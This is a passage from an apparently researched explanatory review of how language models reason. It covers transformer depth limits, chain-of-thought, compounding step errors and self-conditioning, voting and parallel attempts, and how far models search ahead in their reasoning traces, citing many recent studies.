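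TC⁰ is believed to be smaller than the classes above it, but no one has proved this. In August 2026, Kolaitis and Sengupta listed even whether TC⁰ equals P as an open question. AI systems have since proved several long-sought lower bounds, including the separation of VP from VNP, an algebraic analogue of separating P from NP. But none of the results that Aaronson (2026) celebrates in *HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT* separates TC⁰ from NC¹ or P. *Exhaustive Search Is Hard to Beat in Constant Depth* (2026) still describes unconditional lower bounds for general models of computation as "far beyond current techniques".

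### What models manage without written steps

Li and colleagues tested the theory by training small transformers from scratch on a version of the cup problem in which each move rearranges all five items. Without written steps, accuracy mostly stayed near 20%, the rate expected from guessing among five answers. When the models wrote out the intermediate arrangements, they solved the task well.

Training on a chain of steps also gives a model more information about the task than training on answers alone, so the benefit might have come from better training data. To test this, the researchers trained other models to predict the same intermediate arrangements but didn't let them read those predictions back. These models still failed at rearranging five items. On addition that wraps around at seven, which lies in TC⁰, shallow models trained this way did well at moderate lengths. This difference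 closely fits the theory.

The test of the models with written steps was somewhat artificial, though, because the models did not have to generate a whole trace themselves. The researchers gave them the correct steps so far and measured how often the models predicted every next token correctly.

Feng and colleagues found a similar gap on arithmetic, equations and two dynamic programming problems. Models that answered immediately mostly scored below 60%, while those that learned from worked solutions succeeded and could often solve longer problems than they had trained on.

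Large commercial models can do only a few dependent steps without writing them down. Greenblatt (2026), in *Recent LLMs can do 2-hop and 3-hop latent (no-CoT) reasoning on natural facts*, tested models on questions that chain several facts together, such as which element's atomic number is the age at which Nikola Tesla died. The model has to recall that Tesla died at 86 and then that element 86 is radon, without writing "86" first. Gemini 3 Pro answered 60% of two-fact questions and 34% of three-fact questions correctly. Every model tested was at or near chance on four-fact questions. GPT-4, released in 2023, answered only about 10% of two-fact questions correctly, so this ability has improved, and newer models may do better.

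A model with dozens of layers has room for far more than four steps in sequence, and the combining method needs only 10 rounds for a thousand swaps, so depth alone can't explain why models fail at four facts. More likely, training didn't produce weights that use the layers this way. For example, if the layers that store the second fact come before the layer that works out the first, the model can't look up the second fact in the same pass. Writing "86" solves this problem too, because the next pass starts again from the first layer.

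Sinha and colleagues found the same weakness on their running-sum task. Standard models that had to answer immediately could combine only a few steps. A running sum is in TC⁰, so the theorems don't rule out a single-pass solution. Written steps therefore help even on tasks that don't require them, by replacing a difficult parallel method with an easy sequential one.

### Many short attempts or one long one

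A model can also use extra computation in parallel, by making many short attempts and taking the most common answer. Voting helps when each attempt is more likely to reach the right answer than any particular wrong one. Suppose 30% of attempts find the right cup and the rest split evenly among the other four. In 1,000 attempts, the right cup gets about 300 votes and each wrong one about 175, so the vote is almost certainly correct. If every attempt is a pure guess, the right cup wins only a fifth of the time, however many attempts there are. If 40% of attempts make the same mistake and only 30% are right, adding attempts makes the wrong answer more likely to win.

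Voting doesn't remove the depth limit either. Majority gates can count votes, so a vote over one-pass answers is still a TC⁰ calculation if the number of attempts grows no faster than a fixed power of n. Parallel attempts could replace a long trace by covering every possible trace, but 100 steps with two options each would take about 10³⁰ attempts. Mirtaheri, Edelman and colleagues (2025) proved in *Let Me Think!* that for some network connectivity problems, one long trace can replace exponentially many short ones.

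Many practical tasks are less strictly sequential. In *Reasoning Models Can Be Effective Without Thinking*, Ma, He and colleagues (2025) tested a standard Qwen model that DeepSeek had trained on R1's output. They made the model skip its deliberation by supplying a reasoning trace that contained only a statement that the thinking was finished. At equal token budgets, the model did better without deliberation on seven sets of problems in mathematics, coding and theorem proving, especially when the budget was small. With about 700 tokens on the AMC 2023, an American school mathematics contest, it scored 51.3% without deliberation and 28.9% with it.

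This doesn't contradict the theory, because the model skipped the long exploratory trace but still wrote out the intermediate steps of a solution in its visible answer. The small budget also put the long traces at a disadvantage, since many would have run out of tokens before reaching a conclusion.

Ma and colleagues then generated many such answers in parallel and chose among them, using a program to check the answers where possible and the model's own confidence elsewhere. This matched the accuracy of long deliberation with up to nine times less waiting. The wait is shorter because the attempts run at the same time, but they all use tokens, so total computation may not fall. The method also needs a reliable way to pick the best attempt, which is easier to build for a proof than for most open-ended plans.

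Short attempts run in parallel can match a long trace at equal cost when each has a reasonable chance of success and a program can recognise the successful ones. This may be why Valmeekam and colleagues found that other ways of using computation did as well as o1 at the same price. Parallel attempts are a poor substitute for a long trace when the answer depends on a chain of intermediate states too long for any of them to complete.

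### From possible to learned

A theorem about expressive power shows that suitable weights exist, but not that training will find them, as Merrill and Sabharwal acknowledge. Feng and colleagues' small transformers learned the right procedures from large numbers of correct worked solutions, which training data lacks for most long tasks. A model that writes the wrong steps gains nothing from the extra depth. Li and colleagues cite an earlier experiment in which a model did no better writing a row of dots in place of its working than answering directly.

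The results also depend on the model's design. *Provably Shorter Scratchpads in Hybrid DeltaNet-Attention Decoders* (2026) lists attention type, numerical precision and position encoding among the choices that change what a transformer can compute. Models that combine attention with other kinds of layer may need fewer written steps for the same problem.

The theorems apply to any transformer that writes tokens before its answer, so a standard model prompted to show its working gains the same extra depth per token as a reasoning model. This fits GPT-4.1's good results in HeroBench, where the prompt asked for written working. The need for serial computation explains why intermediate steps help, but not why trained deliberation works better than prompted steps. That difference depends on what reinforcement learning trains the model to write.

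## Staying accurate over many steps

Writing out steps lets a model build on earlier results, but any step can be wrong. Over a long task, a difference in accuracy too small to notice on a single step can determine whether the model finishes. Reasoning models make fewer errors per step, and in one well-controlled test, their earlier errors did not make later ones more likely.

### How small errors compound

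Suppose a model gets each step right with probability p, whatever happened before, and never repairs a mistake. It completes two steps without error with probability p × p, and H steps with probability p^H. To find the length at which its chance of success has fallen to s, set p^H equal to s and take logarithms:

$$p^H = s \quad\Rightarrow\quad H \ln p = \ln s \quad\Rightarrow\quad H = \frac{\ln s}{\ln p}$$

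With s = 0.5, H is the horizon length. A step accuracy of 99% gives about 69 steps, and 99.9% gives about 693.

| Step accuracy | Steps at 50% success | Steps at 80% success | Success on 10 steps | Success on 200 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 7 | 2 | 35% | almost 0% |
| 99% | 69 | 22 | 90% | 13% |
| 99.9% | 693 | 223 | 99% | 82% |
| 99.99% | 6,931 | 2,231 | 99.9% | 98% |

When p is close to 1, H is roughly 0.693 / (1 − p), so halving the error rate doubles the horizon length. This is why Sinha and colleagues call the slowing progress on short benchmarks an illusion. Raising step accuracy from 99% to 99.9% looks minor on a single-step test, but it makes the model's longest feasible task ten times as long.

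The formula also shows that a wide gap on long tasks doesn't require a new ability. Models with step accuracies of 99% and 99.9% differ in success rate by 9 percentage points on ten-step tasks and by 69 points on 200-step tasks, even if both follow the same plan.

### What the formula leaves out

In real tasks, some steps are much harder than others. In *LEAD*, Pushkin and Abbé (2026) gave reasoning models the solution strategy for Checkers Jumping, a puzzle in which two blocks of coloured pieces swap places, and asked for one move per call. The models almost never failed on most moves, but on a few they failed more than half the time. With voting among repeated attempts at each move, GPT-5.2 succeeded in 96% of runs that needed 288 moves and in none that needed 255. If step accuracy were constant, the shorter runs would have succeeded at least as often as the longer ones. Average step accuracy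 hides these hard steps. If a task has 99 certain steps and one with a 20% chance of success, the average is 99.2%. Raising that average to the power of 100 predicts a 45% chance of completing the task, but the true chance is 20%.

Differences between tasks cause the opposite error, because average step accuracy then underestimates success on long tasks. Suppose a model has a step accuracy of 99.9% on half of its tasks and 98% on the other half. The average, 98.95%, predicts 12% success on tasks of 200 steps, but the model would complete 42%, nearly all of them from the easier half.

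This makes METR's time horizons harder to interpret. In *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025), Ord proposed that a model fails at a constant rate for each minute a human would need to do the task, which would make its 80% horizon about a third of its 50% horizon. Ord has since concluded that the failure rate declines as a task goes on. However, *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (2026) points out that a mixture of easy and hard tasks can produce the same curve of success against task length, even if the failure rate never changes within a task.

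In other experiments, the error rate rises during a run. *A Quantitative Study of Sustained Focus in Large Language Models* (2025) found that accuracy on repetitive tasks was nearly perfect up to a certain length, then collapsed faster than a constant error rate would cause. In *How Fast Do Agents Rot?*, Mittal (2026) tested nine standard models, most released in 2024, and found that step accuracy fell from 58% in the first third of long runs to 44% in the last third. Mittal still describes the overall decline as geometric, meaning that success follows p^H, but the paper's average step accuracy of 61% would then give 2% success over eight steps, not the projected 42%.

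The formula is too pessimistic when people apply it to tokens instead of steps. *Beyond Exponential Decay* (Arbuzov, Dong and Bei, 2025) argues that errors concentrate on a small number of key tokens, in response to the common argument that language models must fail on long outputs because every token carries some risk of error. A trace of 10,000 tokens therefore has far fewer than 10,000 chances to go wrong.

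The last assumption is that a model never repairs a mistake. If a model errs on 1% of steps but catches nine in ten of its errors before they do harm, its horizon length rises from about 69 steps to about 693. *Amplified Does Not Mean Predictive* (2026) found that thinking models recovered from detected failures at two to three times the rate of standard models on benchmarks that reward step-by-step computation, but standard models recovered better on LogiQA2, a logic test. Recovery is also partly separate from reliability. In *Evaluating Long-Horizon Reasoning and Self-Correction in Large Language Models* (Schweim and Ahmad, 2026), GPT-5 led on both, but some smaller models recovered well even though they could not complete especially long chains of tasks.

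### The running-sum experiment

Sinha and colleagues test execution alone with a running-sum task. The prompt lists 100 common five-letter words, each with a whole number between −99 and 99. Each turn names one or more of the words, and the model must reply with only the new total. For example, if "alarm" is 88, "coach" is −31 and "doubt" is −64, and the words are given in that order, one per turn, the correct replies are 88, 57 and −7.

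The researchers scored the replies in two ways. For task accuracy, a run is successful only while every total so far is right. Turn accuracy measures only whether the latest total follows from the one before. If the model wrongly answered 61 after "coach", then −3 after "doubt" would still count as a correct turn. Carrying an old error forward therefore can't explain a fall in turn accuracy.

With one word per turn and thinking off, all but the smallest Qwen3 and Gemma 3 models were almost perfect on the first turn. But even the best, Qwen3-32B, had less than a 50% chance of completing 15 turns without an error. By the formula, that corresponds to a step accuracy of about 95%. Larger models lasted longer, but every model's turn accuracy declined over the run.

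The models performed almost perfectly when they only had to look up a number or add two numbers. Their accuracy declined slowly when they were given the numbers and had to keep a running total, and much faster when they also had to look up each number. Sinha and colleagues conclude that the main difficulty is keeping track of the total while doing other work.

### Planting errors in the history

Accuracy could fall during a run because the text gets longer or because it contains more mistakes, and in an ordinary run both increase together. Sinha and colleagues separated the two by replacing the model's earlier replies with replies of their own, in the same format, with a chosen share of wrong totals. They then measured turn accuracy at turn 100. If every earlier reply is right, any decline since the first turn must come from length. Any further decline as the share of wrong replies rises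 must come from the errors, because the length stays the same. They call this second effect self-conditioning.

Standard models showed both effects, and greater size fixed only the problem with length. Kimi K2, DeepSeek-V3 and the largest standard Qwen3 model, all with more than 200 billion parameters, were almost perfect at turn 100 after an error-free history, but they got worse as the share of planted errors rose. A likely reason is that language models learn to continue a text in the most probable way. The same mechanism that lets a model learn a task from correct examples in its prompt may also lead it to continue a pattern of wrong answers.

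Qwen3 models with thinking on did not self-condition. Their accuracy at turn 100 stayed about the same however many earlier answers were wrong, even when all of them were. Chain-of-thought prompting did not prevent self-conditioning in Gemma 3, but that test was less clean because the researchers had to write the chains of working for the earlier turns, and some of those chains contained errors of their own.

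An error can also persist without making the model less accurate on later steps. In *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability*, Serval (2026) had Qwen3-8B, with thinking off, number 400 records in order while doing other small tasks on each one. The model made no numbering errors in 8,000 steps. When Serval added 10 to one of the model's earlier numbers, the model continued from the wrong number in all 20 runs. Each new number was still one more than the last, so this would not lower turn accuracy. Reminding the model of the true number before each record corrected all 20 runs within two steps.

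Self-conditioning also occurs in more realistic tasks, but the effect may be modest. Wang, An and colleagues (2026), in *The Cost of Failure*, studied agents in ALFWorld, a text simulation of household chores. Qwen3-8B succeeded in 40.1% of runs with no failed actions and in 6.7% of those where failed actions and error messages made up at least 40% of the text. Most of that gap is probably because hard tasks cause more failures. To isolate the effect of the text, the researchers paused runs and inserted one to three failed actions that changed nothing in the simulated house. Success fell by 4.3 to 8.8 percentage points, but inserting neutral text of the same length caused much of the same drop. The errors themselves lowered success by a further 1.9 to 3.8 points.

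This casts doubt on a larger estimate by Sinha and colleagues. They read failed agent runs and judged that about 48% of the failures in ALFWorld, 33% in a shopping simulation and 20% in a test of general assistants resembled self-conditioning. An agent may repeat a mistake because it is copying its earlier ones, but it may also be stuck on something it can't do.

### Why thinking might prevent self-conditioning

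Sinha and colleagues suggest two explanations for the thinking models' stability. Reinforcement learning may have trained them to aim for the right answer instead of the most likely continuation. Alternatively, the models may be less influenced by earlier turns because the software deletes the reasoning trace after each turn, leaving only the answer.

Neither explanation is sufficient by itself. Qwen3 has the same weights with thinking off but still self-conditions, so the training doesn't protect the model unless it also deliberates. The deletion of traces can't explain the difference between the two settings, because the history contains only bare answers in both. Deletion may help explain why thinking did better than chain-of-thought prompting. With prompting, the researchers had to leave the old working in the history, because the models otherwise copied the bare answers and stopped writing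 out their steps. Qwen3 with thinking on kept deliberating at every turn without seeing its old traces, probably because of its training.

Sinha and colleagues observed in the traces that the thinking models did not refer back to their earlier answers. If this is literally true, the models avoided their old errors by adding up every word from the beginning, because there is no other way to reach the new total. It would also mean that the researchers scored these replies against the true total, since a correct total after a wrong one would fail the test for turn accuracy.

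Standard models also improve when their old mistakes are removed from their context. Sinha and colleagues limited Gemma 3 12B's context to its most recent turns, and the fewer turns they kept, the longer it stayed accurate. Hiding old turns gives a model no new ability to plan or check its work. The result therefore favours the view that thinking keeps each step accurate in this task by reducing the influence of earlier errors, which doesn't require the model to keep the whole task in view.

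### When a shorter history helps

Removing old turns works well for a running sum because the latest total contains everything the model needs, but other tasks require more care. *The Silent Cost of Conversation History in LLM Reasoning* (Şenol, 2026) tested three standard models on tracking budgets, stock and similar records for 100 turns. Accuracy fell from about 60% to 10% within 20 turns, although the questions got no harder. When a program replaced the conversation with a correct summary of the current state, accuracy was 52 to 59 percentage points higher. But the summary also corrected the models' mistakes, so removing old turns doesn't account for all of the gain.

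By contrast, Mittal found that giving models a shortened history and a record of the current state made success fall faster as tasks got longer. *You don't need long context* (2026) found that recent frontier models performed about the same when software frequently condensed the history of long agent tasks.

Removing a mistake from an agent's history can also mislead the agent if the mistake still has consequences. Pakhomov, Pang and colleagues (2026), in *Cleaning an Agent's History Hurts When the World Still Holds the Error*, tested GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5 on filling in a grid, such as a weekly plan, in which an earlier agent had entered a wrong value. When the researchers corrected the value in the history but not in the grid, the models' accuracy on the next entries fell from 50% to 44%. When they left the error in the history and added a truthful note about it, accuracy was 66%,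 compared with 51% after a note with no useful information. An agent therefore sometimes needs to know about its errors, even if reading about them has drawbacks.

### Reasoning models are not immune

The stability that Sinha and colleagues found in Qwen3 doesn't extend to every kind of error. In *Contextual Drag* (2026), Cheng, Zhu and colleagues gave 11 reasoning models a problem with one or two wrong solutions, and told them to check each solution before writing their own. The table shows the percentage of correct attempts on ten of the harder AIME 2024 problems.

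| Model | No wrong solution | One wrong solution | Two wrong solutions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 98.8 | 98.8 | 95.0 |
| GPT-5 | 88.8 | 88.1 | 86.3 |
| Qwen3-32B | 65.0 | 41.3 | 30.0 |

The strongest models lost little accuracy, but Qwen3-32B lost more than half. The test had only ten problems, but Qwen3-32B did just as badly on several larger ones. On 653 puzzles that require an arithmetic expression equal to 24, its accuracy fell from 78% to 25% after two wrong solutions. When Cheng and colleagues retested some models with the solution labeled as wrong, accuracy still dropped substantially for most of them. The new answers also resembled the wrong ones in structure.

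This result probably differs from the running sum because the type of history is different. A wrong total such as 61 gives the model very little to imitate, whereas a full solution contains a complete line of reasoning about the same problem the model has to solve. A model's own trace is closer to a full solution. Pushkin and Abbé found that when GPT-5.2 wrote eight moves in one reply, it stayed accurate if its first move was right, so reasoning models still depend on what they have just written.

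### Self-checks and voting

Asking a model to check its work is a poor substitute for trained deliberation in the running-sum task. Sinha and colleagues told models to verify the previous total at each turn and recalculate it if necessary. Gemma 3, with chain-of-thought prompting, did better at first, but the extra text filled its context window sooner, and its accuracy then collapsed. Qwen3 with thinking on barely improved and often failed at the check itself, sometimes by making new arithmetic errors.

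Voting also gave only a small improvement, much less than chain-of-thought prompting did. At each turn, the researchers sampled many direct answers from Gemma 3 12B, using as many tokens in total as a chain-of-thought reply, and took the most common answer.

Yet *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (2025) reports that voting can work extremely well when each step runs in a separate call. Each call receives only the information it needs, so it has no record of old mistakes to copy. Suppose a model gets each move right 92% of the time and its errors are independent, which gives it a horizon length of only 8 moves. If it samples each move repeatedly until one answer leads by three votes, its error rate per move falls from 8% to about 0.07% and its horizon length rises to about 1,050 moves, even if every wrong vote goes to the same answer.

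The same voting procedure makes a model less accurate on hard steps. If the model gets a move right only 40% of the time and makes the same mistake whenever it is wrong, voting reduces its chance of success to 23%. Pushkin and Abbé found this pattern in Checkers Jumping, where o4-mini with voting solved 76% of puzzles that needed 143 moves, 16% of those that needed 168 and none that needed 195.

### Long sums in a single reply

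Sinha and colleagues also tested how many words a model could add up in one turn while getting the right total at least 80% of the time. Without written steps, large standard models such as DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi K2 failed beyond about six words. Chain-of-thought prompting raised the limit considerably, and reasoning models did best. The last column of the table shows the step accuracy each result would require, calculated with the formula.

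| Reasoning model | Words added in one turn | Implied step accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 2,176 | 99.99% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 432 | 99.95% |
| Grok 4 | 384 | 99.94% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 120 | 99.81% |

GPT-5 managed 18 times as many steps as Gemini 2.5 Pro, but the implied difference in per-step accuracy is less than 0.2 percentage points. These models date from 2025, and current ones would probably do better.

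Long chains of reasoning were still difficult for the next generation of models. *LongCoT*, a 2026 benchmark, has 2,500 problems in subjects such as chemistry, mathematics and chess, and some problems take hundreds of thousands of reasoning tokens. Frontier models can handle each step separately, yet GPT-5.2 solved only 9.8% of the problems and Gemini 3 Pro 6.1%. Unlike the running sum, these problems also require the model to navigate a network of dependent steps, so the low scores may reflect poor planning as well as execution errors.

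A transformer could in principle add the numbers in parallel, so Sinha and colleagues repeated the single-turn test with products of 2 × 2 matrices, where the order matters and no fixed-depth method is known. The models could not multiply even two matrices without written steps, but they could multiply many more with thinking. In the 100-turn sum, the models cannot add all the numbers in parallel because the words arrive one at a time.

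A more serious limitation is that the task gives the model the plan. In a real project, a model has to choose among many possible actions, and its choice affects how hard the later steps will be. Adding 2,000 numbers correctly doesn't show that a model can decide which numbers to add. Still, reliable execution may account for much of the advantage in HeroBench too, since thinking reduced Claude Sonnet 4's execution mistakes there far more than its equipment errors.

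## Search, checking and revision in the reasoning trace

When a task doesn't supply a plan, the model has to find one. Its reasoning trace often contains what looks like a search, in which the model proposes an option, tests it, drops it and tries another. Some of this text determines the final answer, but much of it has little effect. In one board game, the text with little effect includes most of the models' lookahead, in which they evaluate a choice by simulating what follows from it.

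### What a trace contains

Suppose a workshop has to schedule four one-hour jobs at 9, 10, 11 and 12 o'clock: a test, a report on the test, a call to the client about the report, and a repair. The client can take the call at 11 or 12, and the mechanic can do the repair only at 11. A trace might go like this:

| Text of the trace | What the model is doing |
|---|---|
| The call needs the report, and the report needs the test. | working backward from the goal |
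| I'll place those three first, then fit in the repair. | setting a subgoal |
| Test at 9, report at 10, call at 11. That leaves 12 for the repair. | trying a schedule |
| But the mechanic is only free at 11. | checking it |
| Wait, the call could move to 12, which frees 11 for the repair. | backtracking |
| Test 9, report 10, repair 11, call 12. The order is right and everyone is free. | checking the new schedule |

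*Cognitive Behaviors that Enable Self-Improving Reasoners* (Gandhi, Chakravarthy and colleagues, 2025) defines four such behaviours: verification, backtracking, subgoal setting and backward chaining (working backward from the goal). *ReasoningFlow* (2026), which maps the structure of traces, also includes forward chaining (combining known facts until they reach the goal).

Gandhi and colleagues counted the four behaviours in Countdown, a game where players combine given numbers to reach a target. For example, 25, 30, 3 and 4 make 32 as (30 − 25 + 3) × 4. Two small models, Qwen-2.5-3B and Llama-3.2-3B, started with similarly low scores. The same reinforcement learning raised Qwen to about 60% and Llama to about 30%. Before this training, Qwen already used all four behaviours more often than Llama, and its scores rose as it began to check and backtrack more.

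To test whether the behaviours caused the difference, the researchers first trained Llama on example traces containing them. After the same reinforcement learning, Llama matched or beat Qwen. Examples that ended in wrong answers worked equally well, but empty traces and filler text of the same length left Llama at 30–35%. The habit of searching therefore mattered more than the correctness of the examples, at least as preparation for reinforcement learning.

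A classifier that counts these behaviours can miss some of them. Late in training, Qwen stopped writing that a result was too high or too low and tried one combination after another until one worked. It was apparently still checking each result, but without writing the words the classifier detects.

### Finding and recovering from errors

Checking helps only if the model can recognise a mistake. In *Are Reasoning LLMs Robust to Interventions on Their Chain-of-Thought?*, von Recum, Girrbach and Akata (2026) tested this ability by asking models to find the first wrong step in a worked solution. The table compares the thinking and standard versions of Qwen3-30B-A3B, which may also differ in training.

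| Type of problem | Standard version | Thinking version |
|---|---|---|
| Sorting words | 2.8% | 50.8% |
| Matching brackets | 15.2% | 38.1% |
| Logical deduction | 57.2% | 76.8% |
| Tracking shuffled objects | 82.9% | 83.8% |
| Arithmetic | 76.0% | 76.4% |

The thinking version was much better at three of the tasks, but there was almost no difference in arithmetic or in tracking objects.

The researchers then inserted wrong steps, invented facts, random characters or Wikipedia paragraphs into the traces of nine reasoning models and let each model continue from there. The models nearly always recovered, though the researchers had chosen only problems that every model could already solve. A single wrong step is also easier to reject than a complete wrong solution. In tests by Cheng and colleagues, a complete wrong solution cut Qwen3-32B's accuracy by more than half.

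Recovery often began with an expression of doubt, such as "wait". Normally about 15% of sentences in a trace expressed doubt. The rate rose sharply after an interruption and returned to normal within about five sentences. Paraphrasing the trace so far removed many of the doubts, and the models then continued in the same confident style, with doubt in only 8% of sentences. Paraphrasing lowered accuracy more consistently than any other change, although it kept the meaning the same. It also shortened the traces of seven of the nine models, by 22% to 62%.

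Adding the word "Wait" after an interruption helped most when the interruption had led a model off topic. On logic problems, it raised the recovery rate by about 20 percentage points when the interruption was the start of an unrelated trace, inserted early in the reasoning. After a wrong step, it raised the rate by less than one point, perhaps because the models already recovered from most wrong steps.

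### Which sentences change the answer

*Thought Anchors* (Bogdan, Macar and colleagues, 2025) used two methods to measure the influence of each sentence in a reasoning trace. The simpler one cuts off the trace after a sentence and makes the model answer immediately. By this measure, calculations have the most influence.

In the other method, the model finishes its reasoning. The researchers generated 100 continuations that included a given sentence and 100 that started just before it. From the second set, they kept those in which the model's next sentence differed in meaning from the original, and compared their final answers with those from the first set. By this measure, sentences in which the model planned or expressed uncertainty, including by backtracking, affected the final answer more than calculations did.

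The scheduling trace shows why the two methods disagree. If the model has to answer just before it suggests moving the call, it will probably get the schedule wrong. Once it has suggested the move, the remaining times follow almost automatically. Deleting the suggestion could lead to a different schedule, but deleting the line that lists those times would make little difference because the model would write it again.

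Bogdan and colleagues also found that certain attention heads, the parts of a transformer that retrieve information from earlier text, concentrate on sentences that plan, check or express uncertainty. Disabling these heads lowered accuracy more than disabling random ones. The main analysis covered only 20 traces from one 14-billion-parameter model on ten difficult mathematics problems.

### Search trees from a board game

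A mathematics trace rarely shows how many alternatives a model compared or how far ahead it looked. *Extracting Search Trees from LLM Reasoning Traces Reveals Myopic Planning* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) measured both in four-in-a-row. Two players take turns placing pieces on any empty square of a 4 × 9 board, and the first to get four in a line wins. The game is probably much rarer in training data than chess, so models are less likely to play from memory.

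The researchers had 27 models play a tournament of 1,404 games, with four games between each pair. They had 9,696 complete traces, from 14 of the models. GPT-5 converted the moves the model considered in each trace into a search tree. The tree starts from the current board and branches into the model's possible moves, then the opponent's replies, then the model's answers to those replies. Its breadth is the number of first moves considered, and its depth is the number of moves the model looks ahead, counting both players' moves.

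Models with larger search trees won more games. GPT-OSS-120B also built larger trees and won more games at high reasoning effort than at medium. Because its weights were the same in both settings, the extra deliberation must have caused the improvement. The larger search may not be the whole reason, since a longer trace also gives the model more chances to read the board correctly.

The searches were shallow, with average maximum depth ranging from 1.00 to 3.48 moves across the models (mean 1.78). An earlier study estimated that people playing the same game searched 4 to 6 moves deep, with experts looking further ahead. Among the models, breadth predicted the win rate (p = 0.0025), but depth did not after controlling for breadth (p = 0.82). The analysis could have missed a modest benefit from depth because it included only 14 models, and breadth and depth tended to rise together.

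### Full-tree and myopic scoring

A model could write out a deep search that has no effect on the move it chooses. To test for this, Chen and colleagues compared rules for predicting each model's move from its search tree. The rules start from a score for each board position. The score adds points for the player's central pieces and unblocked lines of two, three or four, and subtracts points for the opponent's.

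The full-tree rule scores the positions at the ends of the tree and works back to the first move, assuming that each player picks its own best option. The myopic rule scores only the position right after the first move. Suppose a model considers two moves, A and B, and two replies to each. Higher scores are better for the model.

| Move | Score right after the move | Score after reply 1 | Score after reply 2 | Myopic value | Full-tree value |
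|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5 | 1 | 4 | 5 | 1 |
| B | 3 | 2 | 6 | 3 | 2 |

The opponent can answer move A with reply 1 and bring the score down to 1, whereas the worst possible score after move B is 2. The full-tree rule therefore selects B, while the myopic rule selects A because A looks better at first.

The researchers convert the values V into probabilities, so that a better move is more likely but not certain:

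$$P(A) = \frac{e^{V(A)}}{e^{V(A)} + e^{V(B)}}$$

The myopic rule gives move A a probability of 88%, and the full-tree rule gives it 27%. If the model plays A, the myopic rule predicted better. The researchers fitted the points for each pattern separately for every combination of rule and model, and compared the rules' predictions over all the model's usable moves.

They also tested a mixture of the two rules, in which a number γ between 0 and 1 sets the weight of the deeper positions:

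$$V = (1-\gamma)\times\text{score now} + \gamma\times\text{value after the best reply}$$

This is the myopic rule when γ is 0 and the full-tree rule when γ is 1. In the example, B is the better move only when γ exceeds two thirds.

The myopic rule fitted better for all 13 models with enough data. When only one rule was right, it was the myopic rule 1,236 times and the full-tree rule 512 times. The best value of γ was close to zero for every model. In the earlier study of people, by contrast, tree search predicted their moves better than a myopic rule.

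Rules that used the trees still predicted moves better than a rule that scored every legal move. The first moves a model had considered therefore mattered, especially for models that considered only a few.

### The pruning experiment

To test cause and effect, Chen and colleagues deleted parts of three models' reasoning traces and had each model choose again without further reasoning. The table gives the lowest and highest results among the three models.

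| Text removed | Moves that changed |
|---|---|
| Final decision | 0.0–2.1% |
| Final decision and all discussion of the chosen move | 32.0–60.2% |
| Final decision and all discussion of the main rejected move | 0.0–1.2% |
| Final decision and the deeper analysis of the chosen move | 2.5–4.5% |

The discussion of the chosen move clearly influenced the decision, but removing the deeper analysis changed few decisions as long as the paragraphs about the move itself remained. Restoring the paragraphs about the opponent's immediate replies lowered the share of changed decisions only slightly, to 2.1–3.7%.

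This experiment deleted the analysis of later moves but kept paragraphs that mentioned only the first move, which weakens its conclusion. Those paragraphs might contain a verdict, such as "this move is too risky", that the model reached by looking several moves ahead. The model could then repeat its decision by relying on the verdict, without the deleted analysis.

The comparison of scoring rules doesn't have this problem, but "myopic" is a slightly misleading name for the rule that won. An unblocked line of three scores points because it threatens to win on the next move, so a player who uses this score can respond to immediate danger without simulating the opponent's reply. Models that gave more weight to the opponent's threats also won more games.

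### How far the four-in-a-row result extends

GPT-5's errors in reading the traces are unlikely to explain the result. Chen and colleagues compared its trees with trees a person made from 140 traces. The trees had the same maximum depth in 98.6% of cases and matched exactly in 75%, and most mismatches were small. GPT-5 missed more of the deeper moves, finding 97% of moves at depth one and 84% at depth four, but it added wrong moves at a similar rate.

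The choice of scoring patterns could have favoured the myopic rule, so the researchers repeated the analysis with a more general set. The myopic rule still beat the full-tree rule for every model, but γ was no longer zero for DeepSeek-V3.2-Thinking (0.23) or for GPT-OSS-120B at high (0.21) and medium effort (0.44). Some of the models may therefore use a little of their deeper search.

A bigger limitation is that the trace analysis excludes 13 models, including GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, because their developers show only summaries of the reasoning. The result therefore doesn't cover how those models search, and stronger models have appeared since.

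The comparison with people is also uneven, because the models' search depth comes from moves they wrote down, while human search depth comes from a mathematical model fitted to people's choices. A language model might also look a move ahead without writing it down, and that move would not appear in the trees.

Finally, these results come from one game on a small board. Chen and colleagues suggest that ignoring deep positions may be sensible if the model often makes mistakes when simulating them. The model might rely more on simulated steps in a task where it can simulate them more accurately.

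### Can a meaningless trace help?

When playing four-in-a-row, the models chose moves without using much of what they had written in their traces. Kambhampati and other sceptics go further and question whether a trace has to make sense at all.

In *Beyond Semantics*, Valmeekam, Palod and colleagues (2025) trained small transformers from scratch to find routes through mazes. Some models learned only from the routes. Others also learned from traces of A*, a standard search algorithm that explores the most promising squares first. For a third group, the researchers paired each maze with the trace from a different maze.

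| Training text | Maze-like corridors | Open caves |
|---|---|---|
| Route only | 10.0% | – |
| Correct trace, then route | 79.9% | 62.1% |
| Trace of another maze, then route | 83.3% | 95.4% |

The two columns come from models trained on different kinds of maze, and the models tested on caves had not trained on that kind. In both columns, models trained on irrelevant traces did at least as well as those trained on correct ones. In one test, reinforcement learning raised the success rate of a model trained on correct traces from 56% to 89%, even as the share of its correct routes that came with a valid trace fell from 81% to 43%.

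It is unclear why the swapped traces helped. The maze task may need the trace less than it seems to, because the answer is itself a long series of written steps, and the model can use the route so far to generate the next move. The trace might then help in a way that doesn't depend on its meaning, such as by changing what the model learns during training.

Puduppully, Iyer and colleagues (2026), including Kambhampati, provide a useful contrast in *Correct Answers, Invalid Traces*. Each of their school mathematics problems has a single number as its answer, so any written steps have to be in the trace. They trained small models on problems of up to 15 operations and tested them on problems of up to 23. They also swapped traces between problems and scrambled the words in the opening sentences of some traces.

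| Training text | Up to 15 operations | Exactly 15 | 20 | 23 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct traces | 100.0% | 98.8% | 83.3% | 58.0% |
| First 10% of sentences scrambled | 99.9% | 98.5% | 83.9% | 60.1% |
| First 30% of sentences scrambled | 98.6% | 74.9% | 43.5% | 27.8% |
| Traces from other problems | 81.7% | 19.9% | 16.5% | 17.4% |
| No trace | 87.6% | 24.7% | 18.0% | 17.7% |

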